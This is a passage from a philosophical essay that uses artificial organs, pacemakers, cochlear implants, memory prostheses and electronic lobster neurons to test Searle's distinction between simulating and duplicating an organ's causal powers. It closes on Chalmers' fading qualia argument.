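Brinz says that this fits our intuitions, which is probably true for the metal heart. It is more doubtful that the printed heart is an archetype of a duplicate. Many people would say that it duplicates heart *tissue*, and that an organ that has never pumped is at most an unfinished heart. Brinz could accept that wording without changing the definitions, since a model of anatomy only supports conclusions about anatomy.

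### The artificial stomach

Searle had applied his argument about storms to the stomach in 1999, when he reviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil predicted that people would copy their minds onto computers. Searle replied that nobody thinks a computer running a perfect simulation of digestion could digest a pizza if we stuffed one into it.

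Kurzweil's answer appeared in The New York Review of Books the next month. He said he was describing a third category, "functionally equivalent re-creation", distinct from both a simulation and a re-creation of the real thing. A properly designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza, though a computer simulation can't. He wanted to do the same for the brain by re-creating its causal powers.

Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous between simulation and duplication, because it leaves open what the two things are equivalent at doing. His pocket calculator is equivalent to him, or better, at producing the answers to sums, but not at producing the conscious thoughts he has while working them out.

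The artificial stomach can be a duplicate or a simulation, depending on what it does, so it doesn't establish a third category. If it is a warm container of acid and enzymes that breaks a pizza down into smaller molecules, it really digests the pizza, and Searle would call it a duplicate, as he does the artificial heart. If it only prints a list of the molecules that a stomach would produce, it is a simulation, and the pizza remains undigested. Either device could be called "functionally equivalent" to a stomach, depending on whether we want digested food or correct predictions.

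But "duplicate" is incomplete in much the same way. A real stomach also releases hormones that affect appetite. The container of acid might break down food as well as a stomach does without making anyone hungry, just as a SynCardia heart moves blood as well as a real heart but doesn't release BNP. Searle's question about Kurzweil's phrase, "What exactly functions to do exactly what?", is therefore also worth asking about Searle's own use of "duplicate".

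Kurzweil and Searle also agreed more than their tone suggests. Kurzweil accused Searle of thinking that nothing can be conscious unless it squirts neurotransmitters, but Searle pointed out that he had allowed for artificial hardware with a different chemistry, provided it had the brain's power to cause consciousness. They disagreed about whether copying the brain's methods of processing information would be like building an artificial stomach or like simulating one, and the examples of artificial organs can't settle that question.

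In his review, Searle recommended working out how the brain produces consciousness and then building a machine with an equally effective mechanism. He said that people had built the artificial heart by steps like these. That is partly true, but he doesn't mention that engineers knew what result they wanted and could measure it. For decades they tried to imitate the heart's beat, and they may now get more durable pumps by no longer doing so. "We never built an airplane with flapping wings," says William Cohn, a surgeon who works on BiVACOR, in Bagley's article.

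BiVACOR's designers used computer models of blood flow, but the models often failed to predict what would happen, so the designers relied on bench tests with real blood. Someone building an artificial brain could test its behaviour in a similar way, but not whether it was conscious.

### Can an organ's function tell us which powers matter?

One natural way to shorten the list of powers is to keep only those that belong to the organ's biological function. Pumping blood is a function of the heart and the thumping noise it makes is a by-product, so an artificial heart has to pump but may be silent.

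In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle repeated his trivial claim about the brain, writing that any other cause of consciousness must have the "relevant causal powers". This requirement could easily be circular. If "relevant" just means "whichever powers produce consciousness", we can't use it to find out whether a new machine is conscious, because we would already need to know that to tell whether the machine has those powers. The same kind of definition is harmless for pumping only because we can measure blood flow directly.

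A theory of function can avoid circularity if it identifies functions without mentioning duplicates. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan have argued that an organ's function is whatever effect natural selection favoured it for. Animals whose hearts moved blood better left more offspring, while the sound of the heartbeat presumably made no difference. Biologists can investigate which effect was selected for without having seen an artificial heart, so the answer doesn't depend on which devices we hope will count as duplicates.

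But an organ can have several functions. Regulating salt and water presumably helped animals to survive too, so on this account the heart's functions include both pumping blood and secreting hormones, and an artificial heart performs only the first. The list of functions also depends on what biologists have discovered so far. They identified the first of the heart's natriuretic hormones only in the early 1980s, so when Cooley removed a patient's heart in 1969, he could not have known that it also secreted hormones.

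Robert Cummins developed a rival account, in which an organ's function is its contribution to some ability of the larger system. This account isn't circular either, but we have to choose the ability. The heart contributes to circulation by pumping, and to fluid balance partly by releasing hormones. A surgeon and a kidney specialist could therefore list different functions for the heart without either being mistaken.

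Searle would have trouble using function as an objective guide. In his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*, he calls computation one of the "observer-relative, functional phenomena", and he takes a similar view of organs. It is a fact that the heart pumps blood, but he thinks pumping is its *function* only relative to our interest in things like survival. That needn't make the choice of function arbitrary, since nearly everyone with a failing heart has that interest.

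Neither account settles how detailed a description of the heart's function should be, or whether it should include a pulse. Natural selection favoured hearts that beat, because muscle works by contracting and relaxing, but the pulse may be a by-product, like the thump, rather than useful in itself. Some people have lived for more than a decade with spinning assist pumps, so a normal pulse doesn't seem necessary for survival, though it could still benefit patients in other ways.

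Function is less help when people disagree about what an organ is for. Biologists used to regard the appendix, for example, as a useless leftover, but some now think it shelters helpful gut bacteria, and others emphasize its immune tissue. A small plastic pouch might do as an artificial appendix if the organ's job is to shelter bacteria, but not if its job is immune defence. If the appendix has no job, there is nothing for an artificial one to do. We can't decide whether the pouch is a duplicate until we know which view is right, which more research could settle.

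Research into the brain's biological functions might not be enough to tell whether an artificial brain duplicates a real one. Brains control behaviour, but philosophers disagree about whether consciousness helps them do so or merely accompanies the process. If consciousness were a by-product, like the heart's thump, an artificial brain could perform every biological function of a real one without being conscious. A test based on function would still count it as a duplicate, because the test would not check for consciousness.

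## Pacemakers

A pacemaker does less than an artificial heart. It triggers heartbeats, which are normally triggered by a small patch of tissue called the sinus node, and leaves the pumping to the patient's own muscle. We can therefore compare several things that share a single outward power, starting a heartbeat.

### How the heart starts a beat

The sinus node is a thin piece of tissue in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. The inside of each cell is electrically negative compared with the outside. In ordinary heart muscle this voltage holds steady between beats until a neighbouring cell disturbs it, but in a node cell it drifts upwards on its own. The cell fires at about −40 millivolts, the threshold given in *The Cardiac Pacemaker Story*. Its voltage then shoots up, falls back and starts to drift again.

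Suppose a cell starts at −60 millivolts and drifts up by 40 millivolts a second. It reaches the threshold after half a second, and if firing and recovery take another 0.3 seconds, the heart beats 75 times a minute. If adrenaline doubles the speed of the drift, the cell reaches the threshold in a quarter of a second and the heart rate rises to about 109 beats a minute.

Several flows of ions produce the drift, and Carmeliet (2019) describes their proposed order in *Pacemaking in cardiac tissue. From IK2 to a coupled‐clock system*. The flow of potassium out of the cell declines, and the funny current begins to bring positive ions in. Some calcium enters, and the cell releases more from an internal store. A protein in the membrane then swaps this calcium for sodium, which brings in more charge than it removes, until the voltage is high enough to open another set of calcium channels. According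 to *What makes the sinoatrial node tick?*, the internal store can release calcium rhythmically even when the membrane's voltage doesn't change, so the cell has two linked clocks. The cell can also keep going without part of this mechanism. *Ca2+-Clock-Dependent Pacemaking in the Sinus Node Is Impaired in Mice* reports that mouse hearts lacking the main channel for the funny current still beat, though their rate drops by up to half.

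When the node fires, current flows into the neighbouring muscle cells and brings them to threshold. The wave crosses the upper chambers, passes through a second node and runs down fast fibres into the lower chambers, which contract. *Functional role of voltage gated Ca2+ channels in heart automaticity* adds that the second node and the fibres have slower rhythms of their own and can take over if the signal from above fails.

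### How an electronic pacemaker does it

An implanted pacemaker is a sealed case containing a battery and electronics, usually with one or more insulated wires running into the heart. It typically sends a pulse of two or three volts lasting about half a millisecond. The pulse brings the muscle cells near the tip of the wire to their firing threshold, and an electrical wave spreads from there.

A pulse that is too weak doesn't trigger a heartbeat, so doctors find the lowest voltage that does and set the pacemaker well above it. BioniChaos' *Cardiovascular Pacemaker Simulation* (2026), a browser-based teaching program, starts with pulses of 3.5 volts and a simulated heart that needs 1.2.

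A pacemaker supplies almost none of the energy for a heartbeat. A pulse of 2.5 volts lasting 0.4 milliseconds, through a resistance of 500 ohms, delivers 5 millionths of a joule. The left side of the heart does about 0.87 joules of work, roughly 170,000 times as much, to push out 70 millilitres of blood against an average pressure of 93 millimetres of mercury.

The simplest pacemakers send pulses at a fixed rate, such as one every second, whatever the heart is doing. This wastes the battery when the heart is beating by itself, and a pulse at the wrong moment can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm. An on-demand pacemaker also uses its wire to sense the heart's own electrical activity, a signal of a few thousandths of a volt. If its rate is set to 60 beats a minute, it waits one second after each beat and sends a pulse only if no natural beat comes within that second. A natural beat restarts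 the wait.

A rate-responsive pacemaker paces the heart faster when a sensor detects movement or faster breathing. Many pacemakers have wires in an upper and a lower chamber of the heart. If the sinus node works but its signal can't reach the lower chambers, such a device can detect each beat in the upper chamber and trigger the lower one a fraction of a second later.

### What the device leaves out

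Like the sinus node, a pacemaker can start a wave of contraction in living heart muscle, but it has no funny current or store of calcium. A modern device switches on its output when a digital counter reaches a set number, whereas the node's voltage drifts to a threshold. In contrast, the voltages in Van der Pol's electrical heart of 1928 built up and switched somewhat like a pacemaker cell's, but they moved no muscle.

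The device also lacks most of the node's sensitivity to the rest of the body. The vagus nerve slows the node and adrenaline speeds it up. *Gene Therapy for Cardiac Arrhythmias* lists poor responsiveness to such signals among the drawbacks of electronic pacemakers. A motion sensor will raise the rate for a patient climbing stairs, but not for one sitting still and watching a frightening film. A two-chamber device avoids the problem if the patient's own node is healthy, because it follows the node, but it then replaces the connection between the chambers and not the node.

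A pacemaker duplicates the sinoatrial node's ability to trigger a heartbeat, but at most a small part of its ability to match the heart rate to the body's needs.

### Pacemakers made from heart muscle

Some researchers are trying to restore the inner process too, by giving ordinary heart muscle the genes to set its own rhythm. One method adds a gene for a channel that carries the funny current. Another adds TBX18, a gene that helps build the sinus node in an embryo, to try to turn muscle cells into node cells.

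In *Transient pacing in pigs with complete heart block*, Wolfson, Kim and colleagues (2024) injected RNA copies of TBX18 into the hearts of pigs whose lower chambers no longer received the node's signal. The treated hearts paced themselves for most of a month. Their rate rose when the pigs were fed, and it followed the pigs' activity with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.21 in pigs given a dummy gene. These comparisons involved only four treated pigs and two controls. All the pigs had a backup on-demand electronic pacemaker set to 50 beats a minute, and they relied on it more as the weeks went by.

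*AAV-mediated long-term TBX18 expression causes cardiac fibrosis* (Wang, Rivaud and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether TBX18 makes node cells. The team first repeated an older method in rats, using a virus to carry the gene. A virus carrying only a fluorescent marker produced as much pacing as one carrying TBX18, so inflammation from the virus probably caused the pacing. With a gentler virus, a high dose of TBX18 scarred nine out of ten mouse hearts. A much lower dose caused no scarring, but it didn't pace the hearts of rats with a blocked signal.

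When the team took muscle cells out of mice given the low dose, all eight that they tested fired spontaneously, compared with one of eight untreated cells. But the treated cells had no detectable funny current. The researchers think the cells fired because their potassium currents had weakened, which left their voltage unstable. These living heart cells fired without a trigger but through the wrong inner process, so using the right material doesn't guarantee the right process.

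The funny-current gene did better, pacing the rats' hearts reliably, though only after a dose of a drug that acts like adrenaline. Even then, the cells' overall gene activity didn't resemble that of node cells. Wang and colleagues conclude that the treated cells remained working muscle cells with an extra channel, so the gene had restored one part of the node's process.

The two teams used different animals and delivered the gene differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues also suggest that earlier experimenters injected TBX18 near tissue that could already set a rhythm. For now, biological pacemakers match the node's inner process more closely than electronic ones do, but they are much worse at keeping a heart beating.

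### Whether the power is in the program

A modern electronic pacemaker contains a small computer whose program times the pulses, and those pulses make a real heart beat. So the fact that a device is digital doesn't show that it only simulates its target. A weather model doesn't get people wet because it isn't connected to anything that makes rain. If its output controlled a sprinkler system, people would get wet.

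Someone who agrees with Searle might reply that the electrodes and battery make the heart beat and the program doesn't. One way to check is to change one part at a time. The BioniChaos program follows much the same rules as a real pacemaker but affects only the heart on the screen, so the program isn't enough. It also isn't necessary for starting a beat, since the first implanted pacemakers, around 1960, had a few transistors and no program. But a battery and an electrode can't keep a heart going without something to time the pulses.

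A pacemaker can deliver the same pulse and have no effect on the heart if the wire slips out of place or the muscle around its tip becomes less sensitive.

Which part of a pacemaker has the power to start a heartbeat depends, I think, on how we describe that power. The circuit and wire that deliver the pulse have the power to start one beat, if the muscle can respond. Starting a beat *only when the heart has missed one* takes the whole device, including the program or a circuit that does the same job.

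Searle could accept all of this, because he allowed that a machine running a program might have further powers for some other reason. In a pacemaker, that reason is the electrode. If understanding is like pumping and not like adding, a computer would also need a counterpart to the electrode, and nobody knows what that would be.

### A pacemaker that follows breathing

The timing of the pulses can matter a great deal even when the pulses stay the same. In healthy people at rest, the heart speeds up slightly with each breath in and slows down with each breath out. People with heart failure largely lose this variation. Ordinary pacemakers can't restore it, because even those that respond to breathing follow its average rate rather than each breath.

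Alain Nogaret, a physicist at the University of Bath, and his colleagues built a pacemaker that varies heart rate within each breath. *Utility of a Novel Biofeedback Device for Within-Breath Modulation of Heart Rate* (O'Callaghan, Chauhan and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works in rats. Electrodes pick up a signal of less than a ten-thousandth of a volt from the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle. The device amplifies and smooths this signal and turns it into a current. The current feeds an analog circuit whose voltage follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard equations for how a nerve cell fires. More current makes the circuit fire faster, so its pulses come closer together as the animal breathes in. Each pulse lasts about 2 milliseconds and can reach 4 volts, enough to trigger the heart directly.

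The team had first connected a version with two such circuits to the vagus nerve. This made the rats' breathing erratic unless the researchers cut the nerve above the electrode, which is one reason they switched to pacing the heart itself.

The pacemaker resembles the natural mechanism less than its neuron-like circuit might suggest. Border, Nogaret and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synchronization‐Dissipation in the Cardiorespiratory System* that in the body, groups of nerve cells in the brainstem act through the vagus nerve to slow the heart after each breath in. The pacemaker uses a single artificial neuron in place of the brainstem, the vagus nerve and the sinus node, and it speeds the heart up during the breath in.

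### What happened to the sheep

*Reverse re-modelling chronic heart failure by reinstating heart rate variability* (Shanks, Abukar and colleagues, 2022) tested the device on sheep with heart failure, induced by injecting tiny beads into the arteries that supply the heart. Six sheep had pacing that followed their breathing, six had regular pacing at a similar average rate, and five had none. Over four weeks, the breathing-coupled pacing raised the amount of blood pumped by about 1.4 litres a minute, or 20%, while the amount fell with regular pacing.

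The researchers also paced three sheep with a variation of the same size that wasn't linked to their breathing. Their blood flow dropped by about 2 litres a minute within a week. The team had to put one animal down and stopped the experiment. All the paced sheep received similar pulses, of 1.5 to 2.5 volts and 2 milliseconds, so the pattern of the pulses apparently made the difference.

These groups are very small, but a second study, in new sheep, found much the same. Shanks, Pachen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinstating respiratory heart rate variability improves hemodynamic responses during exercise*, measured a rise of 1.65 litres a minute after two weeks and no significant change under regular pacing. The sheep's hearts also pumped more during exercise than they had before the treatment, even though the researchers switched the pacemaker off for the test.

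Border and colleagues offer a mechanical explanation. Breathing in stretches the tiny blood vessels of the lungs lengthwise, while the surge of blood from a heartbeat widens and shortens them. If the two coincide, they partly cancel out, and the heart wastes less energy deforming the vessels. Their model predicts a saving of about 10% at three heartbeats per breath. But this saving should appear as soon as the device is on, whereas the first group of sheep took about five days to reach the full benefit and about a week to lose it afterwards. Their heart cells had also partly recovered their normal size and structure. Less wasted energy might have started the recovery, but it can't account for the whole effect.

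None of these experiments compared an analog pacemaker with a digital one. Border and colleagues solved the neuron's equations on a computer to work out when the circuit would fire. A digital pacemaker could do the same calculation and send pulses at those times, and the heart would presumably respond the same way, since only the pulses reach it. The analog circuit reacts within microseconds, but that hardly helps when beats are half a second apart. So its real neuron-like voltages may be convenient for getting the timing right but unnecessary for the effect.

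### Trials in patients

Ceryx Medical, which Nogaret co-founded, announced the first human study in November 2024 (Elliot, 2024, *Ceryx Medical Initiates First-In-Human Study of the Cysoni™ RSA Pacemaker*). The first patient was in Waikato, New Zealand, and Inside Government (2026) lists further sites in Adelaide, Melbourne, Bristol and Cardiff.

CEDAR's *Clinical Investigation Plan* (2025) describes the British trial in people with heart failure who have just had bypass surgery. The researchers plan to enrol 54 patients so that 32 are still taking part on the sixth day of pacing. Half of those 32 will have regular pacing. For the others, a sensor attached to tubes in the nose will detect each breath, and an added module will make a standard temporary pacemaker run up to 6 beats a minute faster on the breath in and up to 6 slower on the breath out.

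The trial is mainly meant to check that the device delivers this pattern and doesn't cause more irregular heartbeats. The researchers will also measure blood flow, but with so few patients they could easily miss a modest benefit. Ceryx is paying for the trial and has the final say over what the researchers publish.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Respiratory Sinus Arrhythmia (RSA) Pacing Post-CABG Surgery in Patients With HFrEF (RSA-PACE)* lists the trial as enrolling, and the TrialX entry, dated May 2026, still includes a way for patients to contact the researchers. Clinical Research News' *Ceryx Medical Secures $15 Million to Advance Groundbreaking Heart Failure Technology* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Ceryx called its early results "highly encouraging" and said it was developing a permanent implant. The company gave no figures, and none seem to have appeared since.

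## Neural prostheses and electronic neurons wired into living circuits

A pacemaker acts on muscle, while some other implants act on nerve cells, and a few experimental devices also receive signals from them. Researchers can use these devices to check whether the neighbouring living cells behave as they did when the original cells were there.

### Cochlear implants

The cochlea is a coiled, fluid-filled tube in the inner ear. Sound makes a membrane inside it vibrate. High notes shake the near end most, while low notes shake the far end. About 3,500 inner hair cells sit along this membrane. When a vibration bends a hair cell's bristles, the cell releases glutamate, which makes nearby fibres of the auditory nerve fire. People who lose these cells go deaf even if many of the nerve fibres survive.

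A cochlear implant directly stimulates the surviving fibres of the auditory nerve. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a digital processor splits it into frequency bands. Hundreds of times a second, the processor measures the sound's strength in each band and sets the size of a current pulse to match. The pulses go to between 12 and 22 electrodes on a thin strip inside the cochlea. The high bands go to the electrodes at the near end, where hair cells used to detect high notes.

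The signal is very coarse. Even with 22 electrodes, each one replaces about 160 hair cells. If 16 bands cover the range from 200 to 8,000 hertz in equal musical steps, each band is about four semitones wide, so whistling the first three notes of "Three Blind Mice" could activate only one or two electrodes. Within each band, the processor mostly keeps the changes in loudness and discards the finer detail of the wave.

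This is still enough to understand speech. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues split recorded speech into a few bands and replaced the sound in each band with noise that varied in loudness the same way. With only three or four bands, practised listeners with normal hearing understood most of the words in simple sentences. Many implant users can hold a conversation in a quiet room, but they find it much harder to follow melodies or a conversation in a noisy restaurant.

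So the implant duplicates the hair cells' outward power if the test is following a sentence, but not if it is following a tune. Users also tend to understand more after months of practice, as their brains learn to interpret the new signal, so the restored hearing is partly due to the brain.

### A prosthesis for memory

People need the hippocampus to form new memories. In this part of the brain, cells in a region called CA3 send signals to cells in a region called CA1. Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and colleagues have been developing a prosthesis to bridge this connection when it is damaged. It records spikes in CA3, calculates which spikes CA1 should produce in response, and stimulates CA1 accordingly. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* contrasts the prosthesis with ordinary deep brain stimulation, which typically delivers a fixed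 pattern of pulses.

The calculation uses a "multi-input, multi-output" model described in *Memory Prosthesis*. The model converts incoming spikes into a changing voltage, adjusts it for the output's own recent spikes, adds noise, and predicts a new spike when the total crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and each incoming spike adds 0.6, which then fades. Two spikes then trigger an output only if they arrive close together. The researchers fit the actual values to recordings, so they don't need to know what the ion channels or synapses are doing.

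According to the same account, rats with a chemically damaged link between CA3 and CA1 had a success rate of over 90% on a memory task with the device and under 50% without it. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that stimulation patterns taken from one rat's brain improved another rat's performance.

The human volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to help doctors find the source of their seizures. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reported that memory performance rose 35 to 37% over baseline. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a recent review, says the trial had eight patients.

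Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 people from the same pool. The patients saw a picture on a screen, touched it, and after a short delay picked it out from among others. At least 15 minutes later, they rated how familiar several pictures looked. During some trials, the researchers stimulated CA1 for four seconds as the picture appeared. They used either a pattern that the model predicted would help or a "wrong" one, which was random or belonged to a different category of picture. The patients recognized these shares of the pictures:

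| Patients | Model's pattern | No stimulation | Wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head injury (11) | 81.1% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or milder injuries (7) | 75.4% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Serious head injury (7) | 80.5% | 70.6% | 60.2% |

The improvement is about ten percentage points in each group, or roughly 15% of the starting score. The 35% in the earlier announcement is also a relative figure, so it doesn't mean 35 more pictures in every hundred. Roeder and colleagues conclude that people with brain injuries benefited more, but the combined figures don't show this.

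The figures may also be too favorable. One version of the model made performance worse whenever the picture was of a building, and the researchers excluded those trials because they thought they had defined the category badly. They may be right, but the same failure would still matter to a patient.

The wrong patterns are the most useful part of the experiment. *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* explains that recording a pattern of spikes while someone forms a memory can't show that the pattern causes the memory. Researchers have to change the pattern and see what happens. Since the wrong patterns didn't help, the benefit probably came from the timing and location of the pulses, not just the extra current.

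But these patients still had their own CA3 and CA1 cells, so the stimulation added to those cells' activity rather than replacing it. The rat experiment is better evidence that the device can substitute for a missing connection.

A later version doesn't calculate CA1 activity from CA3 activity during stimulation. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) worked out a fixed stimulation pattern for each patient in each of five image categories, such as animals or tools, and played it back whenever a picture from that category appeared. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and it improved almost twice as often as it got worse. In patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, improvements outnumbered declines by more than four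 to one. Twelve of the 14 patients had also been in the 2022 analysis, so these results aren't an independent confirmation.

If a fixed recording can sometimes also improve memory, better memory isn't good evidence that a device reproduces the process by which CA3 drives CA1.

More recent work shows clearer progress in reading these signals than in treatment. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports that a model could use patients' spikes to predict which category of picture they were looking at, with average scores from 0.29 to 0.50, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Advances in neuroprostheses* still calls memory prostheses "largely exploratory", which seems fair because they have been tested in small trials on people with temporary electrodes.

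### An electronic neuron in a lobster

The closest precedent for a substitute neuron comes from the California spiny lobster. The fourteen nerve cells of its pyloric circuit control the muscles that move shredded food out of the stomach. One cell, AB, acts as a pacemaker. It has direct electrical connections to two PD cells, and together the three set the rhythm for the rest.

In 1999 a team at the University of California, San Diego, replaced one of these cells with an electronic circuit. The parts cost $7.50, according to the press release (UCSD, 1999). "We found a way to replace the neuron without getting lost in the details," said Rob Elson, one of the researchers.

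Instead of modelling each ion channel, the team looked for the simplest equations that would produce the right voltages. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give a version with four variables. With their constants, and without the fourth variable, it becomes:

x′ = y + 3x² − x³ − 0.99z + 3.024

y′ = 1.01 − 5.0128x² − y

z′ = 0.00215 × (3.966(x + 1.605) − z)

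Here x stands for the voltage across the cell's membrane, y for a fast flow of ions and z for a slow one. When x is 1, z drifts towards about 10.3, and when x is −1, it drifts towards about 2.4. So z builds up while the cell fires, and the term −0.99z pulls the voltage down until the firing stops. Then z falls and another burst begins. The fourth variable changes even more slowly and stands for processes such as the movement of calcium in and out of stores inside the cell. It makes the burst lengths vary more, as they do in the living cells.

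The electronic neuron is an analog circuit that obeys these equations, but it represents every variable as a voltage, including those that stand for flows of ions. By the same-quantities test, it matches the model of the neuron only in x. Even then, an amplifier has to scale x to resemble the voltage of the cell that the circuit will work with. This is a common problem, according to *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons* (Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues, 2017), because living and model neurons usually differ in the size and timing of their voltages.

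To connect the circuit to a living cell, the team imitated the direct electrical connections between the lobster's own cells. If the connection has conductance g, the current into the living cell is:

I = g × (electronic neuron's voltage − living cell's voltage)

The electronic neuron receives a current equal and opposite to the one the living neuron receives. For example, a conductance of 200 nanosiemens and a voltage difference of 10 millivolts between the neurons give a current of 2 billionths of an amp. The currents pull the two neurons' voltages toward each other.

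Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) published the replacement experiment in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*. According to Pinto and colleagues, a three-variable electronic neuron replaced the AB cell in its interaction with the two PD cells. Abarbanel and Selverston (2000) write in *Physics and Medicine* that the remaining living cells had fired too irregularly for the muscles to use their signals, and that the electronic neuron restored the natural activity.

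Pinto and colleagues then connected the four-variable version to a PD cell, this time leaving the AB cell in place, so the electronic neuron was an addition. The two fired independently until they were connected, which synchronized their bursts but not the individual spikes within each burst. When the researchers reversed the sign of the connection, which doesn't happen in nature, the two took turns firing.

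Such a simple circuit could restore a rhythm partly because neurons of this kind, though often irregular on their own, can become regular when connected. When Pinto and colleagues joined two irregular electronic neurons, a weak connection left them irregular, but a moderate one made both burst at a steady rate. With the strongest connections they became irregular again, though they stayed in step with each other.

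A regular rhythm is also weaker evidence than it first appears. *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons* (Selverston, 2000) reports that simple, evenly spaced pulses of current could make another irregular cell in the circuit, called LP, fire regularly. A pulse generator, which is not a neuron, might therefore have steadied the PD cells too.

The better evidence is that the electronic neuron and the living cell affected each other, and that the electronic neuron's behaviour changed with the connection between them much as a living neuron's does. Pinto and colleagues found "excellent qualitative agreement" between electrically connected pairs of electronic neurons and electrically connected pairs of living ones, though they had tested the living pairs at far fewer connection strengths. They had no direct measurements from living pairs to compare for the chemical connections common in the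 circuit.

### The dynamic clamp

A digital computer can also take part in a living circuit through a technique called the dynamic clamp. An electrode measures a living cell's voltage. The computer calculates the current that an extra ion channel or synapse would carry at that voltage, and the electrode injects that current into the cell. This changes the cell's voltage, so the cycle repeats, often thousands of times a second.

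Suppose the computer is imitating a synapse that pulls the cell towards −80 millivolts, with a conductance of 50 nanosiemens. When the cell is at −50 millivolts, the current is 50 × (−80 + 50), or −1,500 picoamps. When the cell falls to −60 millivolts, the current shrinks to −1,000 picoamps, as it would at a real synapse, whereas a fixed current would stay at −1,500 picoamps.

The computer can supply a whole neuron in the same way. In the early 1990s, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues, in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, calculated the voltage of an LP cell from equations for its ion channels and updated it every 0.7 milliseconds. They connected this model to a living PD cell and tuned the model to fire at the same time as the living LP cell, which was still in the circuit. When they increased one of the model's currents, the model fired more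 spikes in each burst, and the living PD cell started its next burst later.

Pinto and colleagues write that the same group later replaced living LP, PD and PY cells with the digital neuron, and that it accurately reproduced many aspects of the rhythm. UCSD was therefore wrong to announce the analog neuron as the first artificial neuron to work in a network with living ones.

The digital neuron is a numerical simulation with an interface that delivers real currents. As with a pacemaker, only the current reaches the living cell, whether an analog circuit or a computer controls it. Pinto and colleagues tried both analog hardware and software for their artificial chemical synapses and got identical results. They preferred analog neurons because they were cheap, fast and easy to connect.

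Restoring the rhythm therefore can't show that an analog neuron is a duplicate and a digital one is only a simulation. If restoring the rhythm is enough for duplication, the computer and its electrodes qualify too. Anyone who wants to exclude them has to point to something that happens inside the device.

### What restored function is evidence for

When a circuit works again after someone replaces a part, this is good evidence that the new part can do what the old one did at the connections the researchers tested, but much weaker evidence about how the new part works. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed this with computer models of the pyloric circuit. They simulated 20,250,000 versions with different neurons and synapses, and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters of a related species. In 452,516 versions, about one in 45, all 15 measured features were within the normal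 range. Almost every synapse could be anywhere from absent to very strong, as long as the others compensated for it.

Most versions of the circuit failed to produce a normal rhythm, but hundreds of thousands of different arrangements did produce one. An engineer who found one of these arrangements could not conclude that the lobster's circuit was arranged the same way.

Processes that look alike can become easier to tell apart under unusual conditions. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022) used the dynamic clamp to join pairs of living crab neurons so that each inhibited the other. The cells took turns firing. Depending on the settings, they switched either when the active cell weakened enough to release its partner or when the silent cell recovered enough to shut the active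 cell down. Morozova and colleagues say that the two mechanisms can be practically impossible to tell apart from the spikes alone. But when they warmed the cells, circuits using the first mechanism tended to fail, while those using the second tended to keep going.

The lobster's electronic neuron would probably be easy to tell apart from a living one in this way. Warming the dish would speed up the living cells' ion channels, but the circuit on the bench would carry on as before unless its designers had given it a temperature sensor.

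Restoring a circuit's function also doesn't show that a replacement reproduces effects nobody measured. A living AB cell inhibits other cells in the circuit by releasing glutamate, as Prinz and colleagues describe. An electronic neuron connected only electrically to the PD cells releases none, so it could restore their rhythm without directly affecting the cells that the glutamate would have reached. Engineers could add artificial synapses for those cells or build devices that release glutamate, but they would first have to know that the effect mattered.

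Even the effect on digestion is partly an inference. In the experiment that Pinto and colleagues describe in detail, the nerve cells were in a dish, without a stomach, so researchers could see whether the voltages had the right pattern but not whether they would have moved any food.

UCSD said the team would next replace the other neurons one at a time. This would make the test harder in one respect, because errors in each device could add up. But it would also remove the living cells that had served as a check on the first device. If all 14 neurons were electronic, only the lobster's muscles could show whether the circuit was sending the right signals, and they respond to the circuit's output however it is produced.

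## Replacing a neuron, and how finely its causal powers must be matched

The San Diego team hoped to replace a lobster's neurons one at a time. Philosophers had already imagined doing this to a human brain, to work out whether the person would still have a mind at the end.

Pylyshyn (1980), *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, used the idea in a short reply to Searle. He imagined computer chips gradually replacing your brain cells, each chip with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. In a passage quoted in Cao (2022), *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, he predicted that you would probably "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now". If Searle is right, though, you would eventually stop meaning anything by what you said. Pylyshyn intended this as a reason to doubt Searle, since nothing you said or did would show when the meaning had gone.

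### Fading and dancing qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) turned the replacement story into two arguments about consciousness. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Functional organization means the same as his causal topology, the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts.

The fading qualia argument goes like this:

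1. Suppose that a silicon system with your functional organization would have no experience at all. Chalmers calls it Robot.
2. We could get from you to Robot by replacing a few neurons at a time, keeping the organization the same throughout.
3. Along the way, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
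5. If it faded, someone halfway along would see a tepid pink while sincerely judging that he saw bright red. He would reason as well as you do and be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so Robot is probably conscious.

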